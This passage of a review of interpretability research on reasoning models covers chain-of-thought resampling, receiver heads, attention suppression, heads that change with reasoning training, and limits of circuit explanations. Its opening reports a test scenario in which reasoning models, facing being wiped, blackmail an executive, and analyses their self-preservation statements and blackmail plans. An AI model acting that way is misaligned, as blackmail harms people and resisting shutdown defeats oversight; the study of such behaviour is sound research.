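They applied both measures to a test scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all of which led to blackmail. On the original measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. On the stricter one, plans stood out, such as a proposal to threaten the executive with exposure. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal produced a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003.

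The result for self-preservation is informative because a model could easily commit blackmail without writing that it wants to survive. These statements evidently did little to cause the blackmail, though an unwritten motive could still have contributed. The result for plans is less surprising, because a chain that ends in blackmail will almost always contain a plan for it. Keeping only rollouts without such a plan therefore removes most of the blackmail.

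*Thought Branches* also gives a reason to resample rather than edit. When the researchers inserted sentences that might deter the models from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, blackmail rates changed little, whether the researchers had written the sentences or taken them from other chains. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself produced them at that point. Studies that rely on handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much the written reasoning matters.

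### Receiver heads

Resampling an average chain takes about 14,400 rollouts and doesn't show how a sentence has its effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later.

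They measured how uneven these scores are with kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(a-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $a$ is a sentence's attention score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A head's kurtosis would be about 98 if it gave one sentence in a hundred a high score and all the others the same low one, and 1 if it gave half the sentences the high score. The researchers call heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads".

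When kurtosis was calculated separately on two halves of the problems, the correlation across heads was 0.67, so largely the same heads concentrate their attention in both halves. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly selected heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

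Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to computations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, where many of the sentences that such heads attended to strongly were about planning or reflection. A sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but the sentences that follow it are closer on average, which raises it.

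Removing the heads gave only weak evidence that they are special. Removing 128 of the model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change its accuracy on 32 problems. The control in the last column removed other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference between the two groups is clear only when 512 heads are removed, more than a quarter of the total. Even then, the heads may matter for some reason other than their attention to plans. A more precise test would leave the heads on and block only their attention to particular sentences.

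### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues kept the text of the chain fixed and stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time, across all heads and layers. At every later token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the block. They averaged the logarithm of these values over each later sentence to measure how strongly the blocked sentence was linked to it.

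This attention suppression was meant to isolate a sentence's direct effects on later sentences. Because the text is fixed, blocking attention to the sentence can't change what the model writes in between. But it does change the internal states of the sentences in between, so some indirect effects remain.

In the base-16 chain, the method found a link from sentence 12, which proposes checking the answer of 20, to sentence 43, where the model gets 19 instead. It also found links from sentence 43 to sentence 65, which is about why the answers differ, and from sentence 12 to sentence 66, which suggests leading zeros. The researchers tentatively interpret these links as a circuit for self-correction. Simple copying could explain part of the pattern, because sentence 12 also mentions a leading zero, and blocking that sentence would stop attention heads from copying from it.

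To compare this with resampling, they needed a second measure of the link between two sentences. They took the probability that the later sentence appears, in similar words, when the earlier one stays in place, and subtracted the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. In a chain about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later decision to recheck every step by 0.32, though the model still got the answer wrong.

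The methods agreed only modestly. The table gives average rank correlations over the 20 chains.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver-head scores and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head scores and attention suppression | 0.19 |

If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that two methods would put a random pair of items in the same order about 57% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Some disagreement is inevitable, since the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation between resampling and suppression was positive in 19 of the 20 chains, so the two do overlap. This supports general claims, such as that plans tend to matter more than computations, but it doesn't justify trusting a method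 that takes less compute to find the decisive sentence in a particular chain. For sentence 13, the good evidence is the jump in accuracy across the rollouts.

AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues that needs less computation, deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. It runs the model once per deletion, or about 150 times for a chain of average length plus its question. The researchers tested it by deleting the highest-ranked sentences together and measuring the drop in a later sentence's log probability. AttriCoT produced a larger drop than attention suppression in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But this test favors AttriCoT because it uses the same kind of deletion.

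AttriCoT also explains only the text the model happened to write. In the base-16 chain, the model converts the number to decimal twice using the same figures, so deleting the first conversion should make the second much harder to predict. Only rollouts could show whether the model needed either conversion to reach 19.

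## What does reasoning training change inside the model?

Resampling can show that a step expressing a plan or a doubt changed an answer, but not why one model writes such steps and another doesn't. Training is only part of the reason, since a prompt with a few worked examples can also make an ordinary model reason step by step. This chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change the weights, so its internal effects are a useful baseline for judging what training adds.

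### What a prompt changes

*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing worked examples with prompts containing only questions and answers, on nine tests and six models with up to 70 billion parameters. With worked examples, the models gave higher probabilities to the tokens of "answer is", and the next-token distribution had lower entropy.

Some of this greater confidence is to be expected, because once a model has written "3 + 2 = 5", it only has to copy the 5 into its answer. The drop in entropy therefore doesn't show that the prompt improved the addition.

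The researchers also counted active neurons (those with a positive activation). On a multiple-choice maths test, worked examples lowered the average number of active neurons per token in Llama-3.1-70B from about 820,000 to 790,000. The differences were largest in the last third of the layers. There, worked examples reduced the number of active neurons on tests with open answers, such as GSM8K, but increased it on tests with a fixed set of options. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt prunes activity when answers are open and amplifies it when the options are fixed. But the averages come from different texts, because a worked answer contains many ordinary words that a direct answer leaves out. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive.

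Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, intervened on the model instead. They ran a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 32 short word problems, once with a worked example and once with a direct answer. Both runs led up to the phrase "The answer is". The researchers took a head's output at one token of the written reasoning and copied it into the direct run, just after that phrase. They measured the effect with

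$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoned}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

where $M$ is the logit of the right answer's token minus the highest logit of any other token. If $M$ is −2 in the direct run, 4 in the reasoned run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

No single head had much effect. The researchers then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech and took the top three heads for each group. Patching all of these heads together moved the direct run's output substantially towards that of the reasoned run. Activations from reasoning about a different problem also helped, though less, so the heads carry more information than just the numbers in one problem. Random activations didn't help.

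Dura and colleagues set these heads to zero to test whether the model needs them. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved.

| Heads set to zero | Bare sum, such as 14 + 312 | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen by patching in reasoning activations | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen by patching in random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

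The heads clearly matter, but the table gives little reason to call them reasoning heads. Removing them also ruined performance on bare sums. Removing heads that the researchers had selected for their response to random noise did nearly as much damage to written reasoning, with a difference of only four problems.

### Heads that enter the circuit after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become important when a model is trained to reason. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they compared three kinds of training:

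- Distillation, in the form of a model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the base model themselves to imitate written solutions.
- Reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from whether the answers are right.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each one's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

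$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answers then score about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's score is positive and less likely if it is negative, regardless of which steps were good.

For each model, Park and colleagues built a circuit from pairs of prompts based on contest problems. For a reasoning model, the "clean" prompt continued with the opening of its own kind of answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The "corrupted" one continued with the base model's style, such as "To determine the". For the base model, the two were swapped. They then scored every connection from one component $u$ to a later component $v$:

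$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $L$ measures how far the model's output has moved, typically by KL divergence. The terms $z$ and $z'$ inside $L$ are the two prompts' embeddings. This method is gradient attribution with the gradient averaged over $m$ points between the two prompts. The researchers kept the 5,000 strongest connections, then removed the weaker ones among them. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

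The base model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 and supervised fine-tuning 34, while reinforcement learning added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. With supervised fine-tuning, about half the new heads appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed until training ended. With reinforcement learning, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. By step 2,500, one of these circuits contained a single new head. Park and colleagues conclude that imitation steadily builds new pathways, while reinforcement learning searches for small changes to existing ones.

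The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where reinforcement learning also brought many heads into the circuit after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect this is because Llama started out worse at mathematics.

"Emergent" is also a strong word for what the method detects. The model has the same heads before and after training, and a head counts as new if its connections move from just below the cutoff to just above it. The prompts are a bigger concern because their opening words differ in style. Some of the new heads may respond to "Okay, so" and have little to do with solving the problem.

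### What happens without the new heads

To test whether the trained models need these heads, Park and colleagues set 5 to 10 of them at a time to zero in two distilled models. For comparison, they also removed heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of the AIME contest, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and an easier mathematics contest (AMC).

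| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
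| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

These results don't support the claim that the new heads are responsible for the models' reasoning. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. On GPQA and AMC, removing the base model's heads lowered scores more than removing the new ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing either set of heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a change of one or two problems could be due to chance.

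Zeroing is also a cruder test than mean ablation. Park and colleagues tried mean ablation in a pilot on AMC, and the score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they removed five new heads or five base-model heads. They chose zeroing partly because mean ablation didn't separate the two groups, but that result is evidence against a special role for the new heads.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether the heads were new. When the researchers zeroed the heads that supposedly emerged in supervised fine-tuning, scores fell almost to zero on all three mathematics tests. But the unablated scores they give for comparison are the base model's. If the ablated scores also come from the base model, it already depended on those heads before fine-tuning.

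In the base model, halving the output of heads that had emerged in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the MATH test from 56.0% to 63.0%. Multiplying the output by 1.3 also raised accuracy, to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. These results are also puzzling, because if the heads performed a useful step of reasoning, we would expect strengthening and weakening them to have opposite effects.

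The evidence on behaviour is easier to interpret. In one example, the base model correctly found that the largest real part of a complex expression was 540. After supervised fine-tuning, the model also reached 540, but then wrote "But wait, hold on", checked its calculation and changed its answer to 286. Park and colleagues found that, because of such overcomplicated solutions, the fine-tuned models got more problems newly wrong than newly right.

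They also studied Qwen3-8B, which lets users switch written reasoning on and off. They found no heads used only when reasoning was on, and switching it off brought many more heads into the circuit. Removing some of these extra heads raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered its AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model did slightly better with the extra heads than without them.

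### Heads that encode correctness and heads that use it

An attention head can contain information about whether the model will answer correctly without affecting the answer. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) distinguish these two properties in *COMPASS*. They gave three open models mathematics problems and asked for answers without explanations. For each head $h$, they averaged the activation at the last token of the prompt separately over the problems the model went on to solve and those it failed. The difference between the two averages is the head's "correctness direction" $\theta_h$.

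Such a direction exists for every head, so they needed a way to find the heads whose direction matters. They compared the first tokens of right and wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, right answers more often began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. If $\Delta p_v$ is how much more often token $v$ begins a right answer than a wrong one, a head's score is

$$s_h = \big(\sigma_h\, \theta_h W_O^h\big) \cdot \sum_v \Delta p_v\, u_v$$

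The first part is what the head would add to the residual stream if its activation moved one standard deviation, $\sigma_h$, along the correctness direction. The second is the direction that favours the first tokens of right answers. The score is therefore direct logit attribution applied to a possible change in the head's activation. Scores were close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers, so Dutta and colleagues chose eight heads from the last layer or two and pushed their activations along their correctness directions while the model answered.

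| Model and test | No steering | Heads that best encode correctness | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

Steering the heads from which a probe could best predict correctness usually made the models worse. On Llama and GSM8K, steering one COMPASS head raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction in all eight lowered it to 46.8%. On MATH-500, steering eight random heads from the same layer gave almost no gain, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction did slight harm. These controls are much better than those in "Thinking Sparks!" and are strong evidence that a few late heads can control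 the outcome.

The heads probably control how the model begins its answer. The steered models started with "To", wrote a short derivation and then gave the result, although the prompt had asked for the answer alone. On a problem about milking sheep, Llama answered "15 kg" without steering, but with steering it added 15 and 30 and got 45. So the heads may carry a tendency to show the working, which leads to more correct answers, rather than an estimate of correctness. Making the model begin with "To" without steering its activations would help to separate these explanations. Wang and Zhou had already found that a different first token could lead a model into correct reasoning.

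### Heads for checking and backtracking

Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in how often they check their work or try another approach. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads tied to these behaviours in several models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled one. They split its reasoning into steps at each blank line and labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They trained a probe on each head's activation at the end of a step to predict the step's label. For some heads, the probe was right more than 85% of the time.

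A head could do this by recording that the word "Wait" had occurred, so the steering results are more informative. After each step, the researchers subtracted the average activation for non-linear steps from the activations of the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes. On one problem, this shortened the solution from 17 steps to 12, while adding the average lengthened it to 45. All three solutions were correct. Across 100 problems, the number of steps changed with the strength of the steering, but it hardly changed when the researchers steered the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes.

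Their final method removes the non-linear component from about 38% of heads, too many to be a small specialised group. On 120 AIME problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters used 16% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.0%. On AMC, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 17.5 points, but that test has only 40 problems. These results show that the models can skip much of their checking on these problems without losing accuracy. The heads may not perform the checking themselves, since they might only affect whether the model starts a new check. They are distinguished by the information a probe can decode from them, whereas the receiver heads are distinguished by their attention to a few earlier sentences.

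A large effect from suppressing attention heads doesn't show that those heads serve only one function. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to assign heads in Llama-3.1-8B to functions such as finding information in the text ("retrieval") and recalling knowledge ("recall"). Suppressing the recall heads lowered accuracy on recall questions to 38.4%, compared with 83.8% when random heads were suppressed. But suppressing the retrieval heads lowered it further, to 33.3%.

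### New mechanisms or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training gives a model new ways to reason or teaches it when to use the ones it has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They worked with nine pairs of models:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
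2. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's residual stream, makes it more likely to write what the reasoning model would write.
3. They let the base model generate text while the reasoning model read along. Where the two predicted the same next token, the base model wrote it unaided. Where they differed, the reasoning model's state determined the category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model.

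They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid made up:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap between the other two. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average, with vectors added at only 5% to 12% of tokens. The average for four distilled models was 11%, and a model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning had a recovery of about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

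The first half of this conclusion has good support. A dozen vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so most of the problem-solving ability must come from the base model. But the reasoning model still processes every token and determines when the vectors are applied, which may give the base model more information than timing alone. For example, it could prompt the base model to check a line exactly where that line contains an error.

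The second half is weaker because it rests on a low score, which could mean either that distilled models have new mechanisms or that a handful of vectors can't reproduce such a different style of writing. Recovery also rose with the size of the distilled models, from almost nothing in the two smallest to 15–20% in the two largest. All four distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and all four reinforcement-learning models came from a single project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the type of training from other differences between the two projects.

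Several other studies find that training mostly reuses what the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics directs problems to reasoning patterns from pretraining and improves those patterns. It found no new patterns. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities.

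In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied small models during GRPO training on tic-tac-toe. Before training, the models chose the best move at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the right answer format. After training, they chose it 27% to 76% of the time. In a middle layer of the best model, information about the stage of the game became much more prominent, while information about whose turn it was became less so. Information about strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained faint throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which information dominates without adding any. However, they trained their sparse autoencoders on general text, so they could have missed a feature that matters only in tic-tac-toe.

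The best evidence that reasoning training can produce new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what its pretraining data contained. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first got better at the simple rules, then began combining several of them into one valid step and reusing these combined steps. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits. After training, it could find short valid solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The combined steps also worked with new variables.

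These results conflict less than they seem to, because "mechanism" can mean a single operation or a whole procedure. A model can learn a new procedure made entirely of old operations, and a hybrid that triggers those operations at the right moments could then recover most of the trained model's accuracy. The remaining disagreement is mainly about imitation. Park and colleagues' head counts support Venhoff and colleagues' claim that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does, but their ablations are too inconsistent to show that the added heads do anything new. A fairer test would be to build hybrids for models trained in different ways from the same base model on the same problems, like the three Qwen versions in the earlier comparison of confidence.

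## How far can these explanations be trusted?

Park and colleagues compared a model's circuit before and after training, which assumes that each model has one circuit for the task. Larger samples would make such comparisons less noisy but would not make the assumption true.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that produce the same behaviour but have as little in common as possible. They treated GPT-2 Small as a network of about 32,500 connections, each carrying one component's output to a later component. An existing search method gives every connection a learnable switch and adjusts the switches while the model's weights stay frozen. The researchers added a fourth term to the loss that this search minimises:

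$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first term rewards right answers from the circuit alone, the second keeps the circuit small, and the third favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. The new term penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses.

They tested this on sentences like the one where John gives Mary a drink. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each ranked the right name above the other every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, close to guessing. On other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

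It seems contradictory that the model fails without the first circuit when nearly all of the second is still in place. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose five components determine the gap between the logits of "cup" and "mug":

| Component | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|
| G | 2.0 |
| H | 1.0 |
| J | 1.5 |
| K | 1.5 |
| L | −3.0 |
| Total | 3.0 |

G and H alone produce a gap of 3, the same as the full model, and so do J and K alone. Removing either pair leaves a gap of 0, so each pair passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. Both pairs are active in every run, unlike the backup heads in self-repair. The two circuits can coexist because L cancels the extra gap they produce together, but neither circuit includes L.

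Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such pairs should exist, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. The proof assumes that the connections' effects on the logits add up, as in the toy example, and that the top token leads by a clear margin. There are so many possible subsets of connections that two of them must have nearly the same total effect. But the number of effects to match grows with the number of prompts. Counting one connection per head and feed-forward block, as the proof does, GPT-2 Small has 156 connections and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ subsets of any one size. If each prompt involves two logits with ten distinguishable values each, the argument stops working at 23 prompts. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the two subsets agree with the full model and not just with each other.

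How much the circuits overlap depends partly on the search. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their connections. The test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits were judged only on the task, but by 34% when they had to reproduce the full next-token distribution.

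The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections: from the input to the first feed-forward block, from that block to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it should attend equally to every position and so lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". If so, the circuit works by counting names, which is not what the head does in the intact model. A circuit could then pass a sufficiency test by a method that the model never uses.

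Chen and colleagues argue that no connection is indispensable, but their results are less clear. They found a circuit that avoided all three connections and exceeded 80% accuracy only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three form a chain, so removing one connection already breaks it.

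### Different wiring or different mechanisms?

The best reply is that circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits continue a repeated sequence of tokens, as induction heads do. Some came from sequences of common tokens and others from sequences of rare ones.

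The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

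This answers only part of the objection. The copying circuits had a substantial common core, but 20 circuits for the name task shared only 20 connections even without the overlap penalty. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their circuits compute the same intermediate results. Swapping internal states between two circuits, as Makou and colleagues did, would test this.

Makou and colleagues also found that the usual test of a circuit can overstate its accuracy. The test keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

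Conversely, one circuit can hide several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed two tasks that a model handles differently, and the circuit search still returned a single circuit that scored well. Circuits found for one variant of a task sometimes worked poorly on other variants, so even a single task may involve more than one mechanism.

How far a circuit can be trusted as an explanation also depends on the size of its units. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks are largely the same from one example of a task to the next, but ablating them damages unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur across examples.

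Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a question whose answer is the intermediate step, the model preferred that step to the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

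Changing the model's preference rarely required the whole group of neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had originally been less confident, but only 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect came from disruption alone, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the right answer's lead considerably.

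### Enough for a prediction, but not all of it

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's prediction by itself, and complete if the prediction collapses without it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured both in a small model that they had designed to be easy to interpret. It has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, but only eight neurons per layer can be active at any token. They trained it on simple children's stories. For a next token with probability $P$ in the full model, they calculated

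$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit alone}}}{P}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{circuit removed}}}{P}$$

A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. For each of 16 prompts, the researchers added neurons until $F$ reached 0.95. They succeeded within 50 neurons for 15 prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The table shows four of these circuits.

| Prompt ends with | Predicted word | Neurons | $F$ | $C$ |
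|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| "went looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| "to find the hidden" | treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| "looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

For "table", the circuit accounts for nearly all of what the neurons contribute. For "mirror", three neurons are enough to produce the word, but removing them leaves about 90% of its probability, so other parts of the model can produce it too. Removing an enlarged circuit of 20 neurons still left 62.5%. Measuring only faithfulness would have made the circuits for the two words look equally good.

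The circuits also include only neurons, and the attention heads stay active. The phrase "looked in the" follows a clause about a girl brushing her hair, and the heads may be able to carry enough of that information to the last position without the three neurons.

Low completeness is a reason to keep looking for other routes, but not to reject the circuit. Low completeness also limits what researchers can infer from coverage figures, such as the finding that neuron communities explained a tenth of prompts within certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

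### What the formal results rule out

Despite its title, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does not prove that interpretability is impossible. It deals with replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how far they can depart from the model when someone rewords a sentence. The researchers collect the internal states that the model reaches for several rewordings and fill in the region $\mathcal{H}$ between them. They call a transcoder $\mathrm{TC}$ equivalent to a feed-forward block $f$ up to a tolerance $\delta$ if

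$$\lVert f(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

This means corresponding entries in the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in the region. A verification program computes a guaranteed upper limit on the largest difference, and a search for inputs with large differences gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch is not just a result of loose upper limits.

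Rewording also changed which features were most active. In the worst cases found for GPT-2's autoencoders, averaged over the layers, about 11 of the 20 strongest features stayed in place when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 5 stayed when a language model rephrased the sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were about 18 and 14. Some of this change comes from the model itself, since GPT-2's top next token changed for 21% of the synonym replacements.

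Accurate replacement networks may still be possible. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one GPT-2 autoencoder with the verification program's limit as part of the loss, the guaranteed limit fell by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording. Ladner and Althoff also verified each layer separately, because the program cannot yet handle the whole model.

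The results matter for attribution graphs like those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rely on a transcoder, but they don't apply to circuits made of a model's own heads and neurons. The correction terms in such a graph fix the transcoder's errors on one prompt, but they aren't guaranteed to fix its errors on a paraphrase. Interventions on the real model, such as replacing Texas with California, are still good evidence about the prompts researchers test.

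*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses three results that set broader limits. Méloux and colleagues showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms, and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed that a match between a network's states and an algorithm's steps reveals almost nothing about the network if researchers can match them in any way they like. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Explanations can still be useful, but researchers have to restrict the kinds of match they allow and accept circuits that may not be the smallest.

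### When two explanations count as the same

If many circuits can implement one algorithm, comparing two circuits directly may be the wrong test. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence from samples:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
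2. Take two variants of one model and one of the other, and check whether the first two have more similar internal states. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other.
3. Repeat this with the models' roles swapped, for $n$ rounds in total, and count the number of times $s$ that the two variants of the same model were closer.

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

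If the models share an algorithm, variants of the same model should be closer only about half the time. Each of the $n$ rounds has two comparisons, so $s$ is then about $n$ and the score is near 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

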